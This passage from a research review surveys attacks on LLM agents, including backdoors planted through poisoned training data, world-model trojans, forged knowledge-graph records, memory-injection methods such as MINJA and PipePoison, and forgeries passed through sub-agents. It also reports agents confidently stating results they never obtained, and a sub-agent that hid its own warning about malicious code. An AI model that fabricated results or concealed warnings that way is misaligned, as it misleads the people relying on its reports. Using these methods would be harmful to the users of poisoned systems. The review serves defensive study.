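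Foerster and colleagues added 210 such examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In tests, its reasoning ended on the wrong problem 63.75% of the time, but its answer did so only 14% of the time. It followed the full detour through all four problems in at most 3% of cases.

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations. The model identified the mismatch between the two problems and returned to the original one in only 17 of 680 cases. Much more often, it completed the false reasoning and then didn't use it in its answer. Special markers separate the reasoning from the answer, and they suspect that the model had learned to associate one marker with the false reasoning and the other with the original problem. When they trained the model with an artificial marker before each stretch of false reasoning and put the same marker at the start of the answer, the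 share of poisoned answers rose from 14% to 19.25%.

Foerster and colleagues call this an emergent robustness, but the training data explains much of it. Every poisoned example paired bad reasoning with a correct answer, so training rewarded the model for disregarding its own reasoning. When they also falsified the answers to the last problem in the chain, the model got that problem wrong 84% of the time.

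An agent's actions take the place of answers, so an attacker who wants a bad plan probably has to alter the recorded actions and not just the reasoning behind them. This helps the defender a little, since actions are shorter and easier to check than reasoning. Checking the reasoning worked badly when Foerster and colleagues asked another model to flag illogical examples. In one set of coding problems, it flagged 64% of the poisoned examples but also 44% of the harmless ones.

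### A poisoned judgement in an automatic workflow

A poisoned model that doesn't do the planning can still ruin a plan if an automatic process acts on its judgements. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team at a critical infrastructure operator that receives thousands of alerts, about 90% of them unimportant. A language model labels each alert benign or malicious, and the team investigates only the malicious ones. The team then switches to a fine-tuned version of the model that scores better on a benchmark, without knowing that someone has trained it to ignore alerts from a user called Alice.

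Karlsen and Eilertsen built the classifier but not the workflow around it. They wrote 1,000 simple alerts, of which 850 were benign, and added 100 malicious alerts from Alice labeled "benign". After training on this mixture, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B both dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test set. Each model classified 82.7% of the validation alerts correctly, up from 18.0% and 17.3% before training.

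These results are weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than they seem. Because most of the alerts were benign, a model that called every alert benign would score about as well as the poisoned models did. Qwen's scores before and after training add up to exactly 100%, as they would if it had first called everything malicious and then everything benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, so the blind spot may not have been specific to Alice. If the models called every alert benign, a team would soon notice that they never raised an alarm.

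The name also wasn't the only cause of the errors. After training on clean data alone, Llama still dismissed 20% of Alice's malicious alerts and Qwen dismissed 71%. The scenario is still a realistic warning about workflows where nobody rechecks dismissed alerts, but the experiment doesn't show how well such a backdoor would stay hidden.

### Planners that imagine the future

Some agents, especially in robotics, plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The planner uses the model to simulate several sequences of actions, estimates the reward for each, and carries out the best. The world model is a forecaster inside the planner, so a backdoor in it works much like one in a numerical forecaster.

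For example, suppose a delivery robot's world model predicts a reward of 8 for the left-hand corridor and 5 for the right-hand one. A sticker on the wall triggers the backdoor, and the model now predicts 9 for the right-hand corridor. The robot compares the two numbers correctly and turns right.

*TrojanWorld* (2026) demonstrates this kind of attack. The attacker plants a backdoor while training the world model, and a physical object in the scene later steers the imagined futures towards a chosen action. The tests covered four benchmarks and three agent systems, including agents that search for a plan at each step and agents with a separately trained policy. No tested repair fully removed the backdoor without making the agent worse at its normal work. *When the World Lies* (2026) also studies backdoored world models for control, and its related work includes attacks through untrusted simulators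 and on models that optimise whole trajectories.

An unpoisoned world model can also be misled. In *TRAP* (2026), a visual trigger changes the ranking of the candidate plans without any change to the training data or weights. This is input tampering in the terms used here, although *TRAP* calls it a backdoor. Kortmann and Cramer's false prices likewise did harm only when they changed the ranking.

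### Few attacks have aimed at a long plan

Few studies have directly tested whether poisoning can corrupt a language model's long-horizon planning. Tasks in τ-Bench and WebArena take many steps, but Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent made a single bad call. The warehouse owner might worry more about an agent that buys slightly too much from one supplier every week for a year, with a sensible reason each time. The experiments on leaked data and gibberish don't show how many poisoned examples it would take to produce that behavior.

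*Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) comes closest. Because a backdoor with one trigger becomes less effective as tasks get longer, it uses a sequence of triggers, each of which prompts the next malicious step. This gave the attacker control over several steps in both specialised agents and general-purpose models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. If something interrupted the sequence, the agent corrected itself and finished the user's task. The poisoned agents also coped better with disturbances than ordinary ones, so a developer who tests for robustness might prefer them.

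A single bad step can also influence later ones without further triggers. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for tracing backdoors through an agent's planning, memory and tool use, describes how each stage's output becomes part of what the next stage reads. A corrupted plan from the first step is therefore still in the agent's context at the tenth.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A developer who downloads a model can examine the model itself, even without being able to screen its training data. Boisvert and colleagues tested one method for doing this, Watch the Weights. It compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, extracts the main directions in which they changed, and measures how strongly the model's internal activity follows these directions on inputs known to be harmless. It then flags any input that produces activity outside the range measured on the harmless ones.

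The method caught every attack, but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. On τ-Bench, most of the harmless examples used to set the normal range came from a general tool-use dataset, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. A developer with better examples might get better results, but would need to know in advance what the agent's normal work looks like.

Searching the model's internal activity for signs of malicious behaviour can also miss a backdoor's effect until close to the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor in pretraining, a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. Simple classifiers that identify the language from the model's internal activity still indicated English well into the later layers.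 The trigger's signal was in a form they couldn't detect, and it turned into French only near the output.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a way to find a trigger without running the model. A fixed formula scores every token in the vocabulary from the weights alone, and the highest-scoring token should be part of the trigger. The developer doesn't need sample data or any prior suspicion. Khilar settled the formula before testing it on new triggers. It identified a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

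Attackers who adapted to the scan could defeat it. In eight models trained with a penalty to hide the trigger, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scan examined, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere and topped the overall list. The models Khilar scanned are also about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned.

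## How do false memories, records and tool results mislead a planner that reasons correctly?

A planner with clean weights still depends on information from outside the model, such as entries in a company database, notes from earlier sessions and replies from tools. An attacker who falsifies one of these changes what the planner reasons from without altering the model.

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tried this on a knowledge graph, a database that stores items as nodes, relations between them as links, and details about each item as properties. The graph had about 42 million nodes and described a large body of software, including which function calls which and which package depends on which. Agents queried it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

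### An invented safeguard in a code database

In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input field, and unprotected software runs them. Programs prevent this by cleaning the input first. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added a chain of three functions to the graph. The first receives a user's request, the second cleans it and the third passes it to the database. Before the change, an agent that looked for this path found nothing and answered that it couldn't confirm any cleaning. Afterwards, it followed the links and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated", although the cleaning function doesn't exist in the real code.

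They designed six attacks of this kind.

| Attack | Change to the graph | What the agent wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake package | 3 nodes added | The attacker's version 99.0.1 is the latest release |
| Dependency chain | 3 nodes added | A malicious library is a legitimate dependency |
| Call chain | 3 nodes added | SQL injection is mitigated |
| Security logging | 4 nodes added | The company monitors its security events, which really go to the attacker |
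| Coding patterns | 6 nodes added | Insecure code is the established way to do a task |
| Changed properties | 1 existing node altered | Somebody has fixed an SQL injection flaw |

The attacker needs write access to the graph, which was too easy to get because the agents' tools shared one database connection that didn't check individual permissions. Any logged-in session could change the data. Changing the source code, by contrast, would have required a review by colleagues and left a record of who did it.

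### How often the models accepted it

To compare models, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues replaced the production graph with a tool that always returned the same false call chain. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had 30 attempts at a yes-or-no question about whether SQL injection was mitigated. The models accepted the false chain in 269 of the 270 attempts, and the remaining attempt timed out. The results were almost the same when the researchers repeated the test with a live, poisoned graph database.

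Acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question. When three of the models were instead told to analyse the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 269 include six guarded answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the raters first classified as mixed. Without them, that model's acceptance rate on the yes-or-no question is 80%.

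Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe the agent's reasoning as correct, and each step does follow from the record. But the record shows only that the graph lists a cleaning function, and the agent concluded that the code contains one. The models hedged more when asked an open question. A human analyst might make the same leap, but the study didn't compare the models with humans.

The quality of the forgery and the way it reached the model also affected whether the model accepted it. The table shows acceptance by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both when the false data came through a tool and when the researchers pasted it into the prompt as text.

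| Forgery | Through a tool | As pasted text |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name, such as "hack_sanitize_v2" | 0% | 0% |
| Reasonable name, but details such as the file extension are wrong | 15–32% | 0% |
| Correct naming and a reference to a security standard | 100% | 100% for Claude, 0% for the others |
| Fake code reviews and test reports as well | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 showed the same split, never accepting the third kind of forgery as text but always accepting it through a tool. A developer who tests a model by pasting false records into a chat window could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

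### What stopped the false records

Giving the agents' tools read-only access blocks the route these attacks used, whichever model is in use. It doesn't protect against someone who corrupts the software that builds the graph.

Showing the agent an earlier snapshot of the graph exposed added nodes, because the cleaning function was missing from the older version. It did not help with altered properties, which models still accepted in 97% to 100% of trials, presumably because developers often update such details. Instructions to verify every tool reply had no measurable effect.

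When asked in a follow-up whether an attacker could have planted that particular function, the models caught the forgery in 97% to 100% of trials. But whoever asks this must already suspect the right function. When the follow-up only invited general doubt about the evidence, the models objected to genuine data exactly as often as to false data.

When the agent had a second tool that searched the source code and found no such function, acceptance fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to two of eight valid trials for GPT-5-mini. Most answers pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. The samples were small, however, and the contradiction was unusually clear. In another test, the agent searched the company's task records, found no mention of the cleaning function, and explained this away by noting that not every code change has a task record. A second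 source therefore helps when a true claim would certainly appear in it.

### A false memory has to pass three stages

A database returns a false record whenever someone asks for it. Misleading an agent through its memory takes more steps, because the agent must first write the false item to memory, then retrieve it in a later session, and then use it in a decision.

Suppose an attacker wants the warehouse's purchasing agent to believe that one supplier never charges for late changes. The attacker publishes the claim on 100 pages that the agent reads. The agent stores 80 of the claims, later retrieves half of those, and acts on half of the ones it retrieves:

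> 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

Only 20 of the 100 attempts affect a purchase. A study that measured only storage would report an 80% success rate, four times the actual rate.

Multiplying the rates works only if each rate covers just the cases that passed the previous stage. Published rates often cover all cases at every stage, and multiplying those gives too low a figure. A stored claim may also have many chances to affect a decision. If the agent looks up suppliers every week, a claim that affects one purchase in twenty will probably affect several within a year.

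### Poisoning memory by asking questions

The early attack AgentPoison (2024) skipped the first stage. According to *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker needs a trigger in the later query and direct write access to the agent's memory. Few outsiders have that access. The paper's own attack, MINJA, requires only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory, as hospital staff might.

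The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a note that A's data is now saved under patient B. The agent looks up B and stores the question and its own reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the note until it is gone. The agent retrieves the earlier records as examples and copies their reasoning, so it keeps redirecting A to B. The final record pairs a normal question with reasoning that starts by redirecting A to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent may retrieve this record and answer with B's prescriptions.

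Across three kinds of agent, MINJA produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and then for 76.8% of the victims' questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57% for patient records with GPT-4 to 99% for online shopping with GPT-4o.

The attack gets harder when memory already contains useful records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA on a health-records agent. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, cut those rates to 6.67% and 0%. Llama still accepted 99.95% of the false records into memory, so measuring storage alone would have greatly overstated the attack's success.

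When the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, and the attacker sent four poisoned queries instead of two, the attack's success rates rose again, to 38% and 27%. The memory would have held about ten records, six genuine and four poisoned, so the search must have returned nearly all of them. These rates mostly measure how often the models used a false record once the search had returned it.

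Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way. Their experiment is too narrow to establish that because it used one pair of patients, far fewer attack queries than the original study, and a search that compares spelling instead of meaning. Dong and colleagues had already found that raising the number of other users' queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on patient records from 69% to 31%, but the rate stayed above 80% for medications and shopping. They suspect that genuine patient records crowd out false ones more easily because patient questions are short and similar. If so, the number of records that resemble the victim's question matters more than the total, and a new patient with few records could still be at risk.

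Screening the attacker's questions had the same weakness as the follow-up questions about the code graph. When told to look for claims that one patient's data is under another's name, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attacks on patient records. With the same instruction, it caught none of the attacks on the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught some of those attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless patient questions.

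### Poisoning memory through a web page

An attacker who can't use the agent can still publish something for it to read. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that names the attacker's server as the official download site for a program. The agent saves this as an installation note and recommends the server weeks later.

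The attacker has to write one text that works at all three stages, and a change that helps at one stage can hurt at another. Zang and colleagues measured this on four earlier attacks. Phrases added to improve retrieval by matching future questions lowered the share of false claims that reached memory intact from 59.4% to 47.3%. The agent's note-taking then removed some of those phrases. Retrieval would have succeeded 93.1% of the time with the original text but succeeded only 77.9% of the time with the agent's version.

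Their method, PipePoison, rehearses the attack on copies of common agent systems that the attacker runs privately. It scores a draft for writing (w), retrieval (r) and use (u), each between 0 and 1, and computes three losses:

> writing: 1 − w
>
> retrieval: w · (1 − r)
>
> use: w · r · (1 − u)

A language model then rewrites the part of the draft that serves the stage with the largest loss. For example, if w = 0.8, r = 1 and u = 0.5, the losses are 0.2, 0 and 0.4, so the model rewrites the part meant to influence the agent's decisions. (A use score, u, of 0.5 means that the memory didn't change the agent's behaviour.) The later losses stay small until the earlier stages work, so the attacker doesn't waste effort improving the final stage of a text that never reaches memory.

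Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison on 12 combinations of agent software and memory system, using GPT-5.4 and 1,000 genuine memories that included the correct answers. On average, the false claim reached memory intact in 76.1% of cases, the agent retrieved a memory derived from the text in 94.2%, and its behaviour met the attacker's goal in 73.4%. That last figure was 54.3% for the best earlier attack and 0.35% for agents without poisoned memories. All three averages count every case, so 73.4% is already the success rate for the whole attack.

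The attack's success rate varied little with the choice of language model, from 73% to 83% across five models. It fell to between 58% and 64% when the attacker had rehearsed on different software and different models from the victim's. It also fell when the agent read the false text among more search results, from 71–76% with one result to 47–52% with ten. With each of the eight defences tested, between 41% and 66% of attempts still succeeded. The most effective defence compared memories and merged those that contradicted each other.

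These rates apply only once the agent has read the text. An attacker on the open web must also get the agent to visit the page, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen.

According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a memory system that deletes duplicates would prevent an earlier attack of this kind, Zombie Agents, which works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times.

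### One poisoned tool reply and weeks of later work

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after the false item reaches memory. Its benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks, such as managing email, making payments or planning travel. The attacker adds text to one tool reply, usually in the first task, and does nothing more. Each later task starts with a fresh context, so the text can affect it only through memory.

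The added text contains instructions, such as to send $10 to a particular account or recommend a particular hotel. This is prompt injection that persists in memory. The results may not carry over to false facts, because an agent only has to believe those, not take an unauthorised action. Karunanidhi's false memories contained no instructions and did serious damage even when they made up a tiny share of the records.

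The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, after an optimiser tailored the text to each one. The "Stored" column is a share of runs, and the other columns are shares of later tasks. For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from all four subject areas.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, long history |
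|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 5.3% |

The systems differed in how much of the attacker's text they stored and returned. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session and sometimes left the text out. Graphiti stored the full session but returned only short statements about how things relate, which often omitted the attacker's instruction. A-MEM and Memora could return whole notes or sessions, so they usually returned the attacker's text. *MemPoison* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate benchmark. Memory systems that kept records intact were the most vulnerable, and those that broke records into facts were more robust. It also found that tool replies and messages from other agents corrupted memory more often than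 users' messages did.

Letta keeps a small core memory that the agent sees before every task. If the attacker's text got into the core, it stayed there, and the agent acted on it almost as often in late tasks as in early ones. After the long history, the text rarely came back and never led to a successful attack.

The low rates in the last column add up over a sequence of tasks. With Memora, the agent carried out the instruction in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs. Following the instruction can also create copies of it, because the agent records what it did and the next search may return that new record along with the original. With the tailored text, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included such a copy.

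Results also varied between models. The table shows the share of later tasks in which each model acted on the text when memory started empty.

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44% | 24% | 29% | 34% |
| Graphiti | 9% | 0.3% | 3% | 2% |
| Letta | 46% | 5% | 35% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 2% | 16% | 7% |
| Memora | 30% | 49% | 39% | 32% |

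Luna has the highest rate in four of the five rows, possibly because the optimiser had worked only with Luna. No model was consistently safe. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, resisted well with Letta but did worst of all with Memora.

Developers can't simply turn these features off. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that store and retrieve more handle long tasks better but also give attackers more openings.

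### Do agents notice a false tool result?

A tool can return a plausible falsehood even when no memory is involved. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with falsified replies from three tools (a web search, a program that runs code and a second language model). On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false replies from each tool. They adopted 68.0% of those from web search, which is consistent with how easily fabricated news swayed the forecasters.

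When the tool returned false replies, many of the models often gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without it. In some cases the model questioned the reply in its written reasoning, and even stated the right answer, but still gave the tool's answer. Agents also tended to make more tool calls when the replies were false, so they may have reacted to the problem without resolving it.

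*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) studied tools that were faulty without an attacker's involvement. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and in 6% to 26% of runs they ended by confidently stating a result they had never obtained. The mistake usually came when the agent first received the bad data and accepted it without noticing anything wrong. Rules for retrying failed calls wouldn't help there, because the agent doesn't know that the call has failed. A second language model that compared the agent's claims with the tool output reduced the fabrications. This check would help less when the tool output itself was false, because the agent's claim would match it.

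A model's own knowledge protects it in some situations. Of the attacks on the code graph, the one that presented insecure code as the company standard mostly failed, with acceptance between 0% and 20%, because the models could recognise the danger from the code in the reply. A search result that contradicts a remembered fact is harder to judge, because the fact may have changed since the model's training, and search tools are meant to supply recent facts. A supplier's current price or tomorrow's solar output is harder still, because the planner has no remembered value to compare it with.

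A verification tool can also mislead a planner when it checks only part of the evidence. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which the evidence implied an impossible location. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that compared only the times, received a positive result and declared the evidence fully consistent.

A range check, the obvious safeguard for numbers, rejects values outside set limits. Nobody seems to have tested whether it makes language-model agents more careful, but it would probably catch only crude forgeries, since GridTroj's false forecasts almost always stayed within physical limits. In the warehouse, a ceiling of 700 kWh would stop a forecast of 6,000 but not the false 600, which is normal for a bright day. To catch the false 600, the agent would have to compare the forecast with a separate, unaltered weather report for the same day.

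## Why does a strong agent accept a poisoned report from a weaker one?

A planner can be misled by a false record that it never reads. Many systems now have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and delegates parts to sub-agents, which are often cheaper models. The warehouse's purchasing agent might have a sub-agent read a hundred supplier notices to find out which supplier charges least for late changes. If one of the notices is forged, the purchasing agent doesn't see it, because it receives only the sub-agent's answer.

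*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a report from a trusted sub-agent. In the paper's simplest attack, a user asks to see the contents of a file. The sub-agent that opens it finds a fake error message saying the file must be run as a program before it can be read. The sub-agent reports the error, and the orchestrator has another sub-agent run the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

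The attack worked on systems that resisted ordinary prompt injection, though the models date from 2024. In several runs, a coding sub-agent identified the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported only success. The orchestrator never received the warning and told the sub-agent to run the code.

### A forged record in a file store

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested newer models with forgeries, most of which contain no instruction. They wrote 180 fictional facts, each with a question that has two possible answers. For example, Kessa Lorn designed the Velra compact and Kessa Cole surveyed a nearby road, and the question is who designed the compact. A model can't answer from its training, and because both names appear in the text, it has to work out which one answers the question.

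Wang and Mannby left the genuine record of each fact in a folder with other files and added one of six kinds of forgery supporting the wrong answer.

| Forgery | What the attacker adds |
|---|---|
| Correction | A notice that somebody has amended the earlier record |
| Gloss | A note, signed by a senior archivist, that readers have misunderstood the record |
| Volume | Several later sources that repeat the false answer |
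| Stacked | All three of the above, as five documents in a store of 35 files |
| Clean correction | The correction notice without its warning signs |
| Injection | An explicit instruction to the reader |

Every forgery had an earlier date than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the accession line (the archive's registration entry) that every genuine record had, so a careful reader could catch it. None of the systems followed the explicit instruction.

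Wang and Mannby ran the test in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, without modifying either product. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the sub-agent was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They took away Opus's file tools so it had to delegate. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol delegated to the smaller GPT-5.6-terra. Codex has no setting that forces delegation, so they instructed the orchestrator to delegate and checked each trial. They also wrote their own 200-line harness, a program that gives models tools and passes messages between them.

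### Reading the store and delegating the reading

The measure was the number of harmful revisions, cases in which the agent answers correctly without the attack but wrongly with it. The table gives this number in 180 trials for the three combinations with the fullest set of comparisons.

| System and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model delegating to weaker | Strong model delegating to a copy of itself |
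|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Opus 5 almost never accepted the stacked forgery when it searched the store itself, but it answered wrongly in 42% of trials when Haiku did the reading. Wang and Mannby repeated the attack in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, where the strong model made no errors in 59 trials alone and 32 errors in 60 when it delegated.

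In Wang and Mannby's own harness, the volume forgery fooled strong orchestrators in none of 540 trials when they worked alone and in 553 of 900 (61%) when they delegated to weaker models. The 61% is a poor guide to current products because it includes pairs such as Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. Wang and Mannby report that the error rate rises steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker, but the sub-agent with the most errors, gpt-oss-20b, is more than two years newer than GPT-3.5-turbo. It had 148 errors in 180 trials, while GPT-3.5-turbo had 118. "Weaker" here has to mean more prone to accept forgeries, which may not match a model's general ability.

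### Is delegation itself the cause?

Wang and Mannby used three controls to find out. In the first, the orchestrator delegated as before but the store contained no forgery. Neither product made an error in 180 trials, so summarising alone doesn't produce wrong answers. In the second, the sub-agent was a copy of the orchestrator. This added almost no errors, so passing a report from one careful agent to another is nearly harmless.

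The third control, the matched brief, keeps the wording of the task the same. An orchestrator that reads the store knows that it has to choose between two names, but when it delegates, it writes its own brief and usually asks for a summary of the store's contents. Wang and Mannby therefore gave the sub-agent the orchestrator's original prompt, word for word. They could do this only in their own harness, because neither Claude Code nor Codex let them rewrite the brief, and they report no separate count for this control. Wording may thus explain part of the result in those two products, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since the copies of the strong model presumably received similar briefs and made almost no errors.

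The controls don't rule out that the way a report arrives affects whether an agent accepts it. Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report in two ways. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a fellow agent. In *Oracle Poisoning*, models likewise found forgeries in a code graph more convincing when they came through a tool than when they were pasted in as text.

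*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) suggests that the tool format alone doesn't explain why a strong agent accepts a poisoned report. Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the color code of an item and planted a false code. The model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result, and never when it came in an earlier statement by the assistant. In a repeat four days later, the model adopted the code from the tool result in 7 of 24 trials, and again never from the assistant's statement. But when the prompt announced two records in advance and asked the model to inspect both, the model adopted the false code in all 60 trials with plain text and in 57 with the tool result.

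The model seems to accept whatever the task presents as the relevant record. A sub-agent's report counts as that record because the orchestrator asked for it. Bronder's test covered only one model and one artificial task, and the model had no evidence that the code was false.

### What the summary left out

Claude Code lets an experimenter read the reports the orchestrator receives. When Opus read the stacked store itself, it pointed out the forgery's missing provenance (the record of where a document came from) in all 180 trials. Haiku's summaries included that warning in only 96 of 180 trials.

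Wrong answers followed 54 of the 84 summaries without the warning (64%) and 21 of the 96 with it (22%). The warning probably helped, but Opus had made only one error in 180 when it found the same problem in the file itself. The orchestrator therefore contributed to the failure too, since it sometimes gave the false answer even though the report mentioned the reason for doubt.

The gloss forgery complicates this explanation. Haiku left out the warning even more often, in 125 of 180 summaries, but only 16 of those led to a wrong answer (13%). Of the 55 summaries that included the warning, 4 did (7%), a difference that could be due to chance. This is likely because a summary without a warning does harm only if it also gives the false answer. The gloss rarely misled Haiku when it worked alone, so many of these summaries were probably incomplete but correct.

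Wang and Mannby suggest that when an orchestrator delegates, it no longer has an occasion to check. Opus averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the stacked store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack also didn't transfer to a code repository, where one text search is enough to check a claim. They present their explanation as a hypothesis because delegation also changes what the orchestrator sees. To test it, they would have to keep the delegation and force or forbid one look at the original record. The difference in tool-call rounds is also weak evidence because Opus had no file tools when it delegated, so it couldn't have opened the record.

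Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator has four sub-agents. One has a risky goal, such as carrying out an instruction planted in a web page, and the other three serve the user. Averaged over 16 systems, the orchestrator acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

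The orchestrator also obtained the risky response almost three times as often when Mao and colleagues swapped the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to its own model family. Acting on a risky response didn't always lead to harm. Kimi-K3 acted on one in 92% of the contradicted cases but had the lowest score for final harm. A language model graded the runs, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96.

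### An agent that sees only the report

Wang and Mannby next simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker misleads a worker, the worker reports its conclusion to an aggregator, and the aggregator gives the final answer without seeing the attack or the source. They tried five models as the aggregator, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregators repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. They had one report, a question with two possible answers and no sign that the report was wrong, so a careful person with the same information would probably have repeated the error too.

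When Wang and Mannby also gave the aggregators the source, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were fooled as often as before. Access to the source also protected weaker models. In a related test, an agent posed as an expert and cited a reference while arguing for the wrong answer. It misled Claude Haiku 4.5 in 112 of 180 trials and Llama-3.1-8B in all 180 when the source was hidden, but never misled either model when the source was visible. Of 13 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo was still misled with the source visible, in half of its trials.

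These sources were short passages, but an orchestrator usually delegates because the material is long, and reading all of it itself would defeat the purpose of delegating. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) recommends that systems at least separate first-hand evidence from relayed claims, since honest agents may keep repeating a falsehood after the agent that introduced it has left.

### Quoting the record or doubting the store

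A safeguard that uses fewer resources is a grounded verifier, which retrieves and quotes the original source before the orchestrator accepts a claim. Wang and Mannby compared it with two other instructions in a real coding harness, with 40 trials each.

| Safeguard | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 40 |
| Sub-agent must quote the original record | 3 of 40 |
| Warning that the store may be unreliable | 1 of 40 |
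| Orchestrator must read the record itself | 0 of 40 |

The quotation and the simple warning both helped, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In simulation, a verifier that quoted the source reduced errors to zero in all three models tested. A verifier that only stated the correct answer did about as well for two of them, although a real verifier would first have to know the answer.

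The simple warning's success is surprising, because general instructions to verify or doubt did little for the agents that queried the poisoned code graph. The warning may have worked because the stores contained forgeries with wrong dates and missing registration lines, which a suspicious agent could notice. Wang and Mannby don't report testing the warning against the clean correction, which lacks these signs. They also don't report how often a suspicious agent rejects genuine records.

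A check works best when the source is reliable and easy to reach. Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool that always returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and never adopted the false code. Mao and colleagues found that checking before acting helped only if the harness returned enough evidence to the orchestrator. Hiding the sub-agents' identities helped more consistently than checking did.

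### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that it is, emphasising that strong orchestrators working alone made only two errors in 1,080 trials. But those trials cover four of the eleven combinations of system and forgery that they report. The error counts for the other seven are below, again out of 180 trials.

| System and forgery | Strong model alone | Strong model delegating to weaker |
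|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | 128 |
| Claude Code, clean correction | 175 | 173 |
| Codex, correction | 172 | 180 |
| Codex, clean correction | 180 | 180 |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | 122 |
| Codex, volume | 0 | 0 |
| Own harness, stacked | 27 | 149 |

Working alone, the strong models made 686 errors in 2,340 trials (29%) across all eleven combinations. They failed almost every time on the clean correction, understandably, because a notice that amends an earlier record and shows no sign of forgery looks exactly like a genuine correction. GPT-5.6-sol also accepted the ordinary correction in 172 trials, despite both warning signs. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that delegation adds harm only where the strong model would catch the forgery and the weaker one would miss it.

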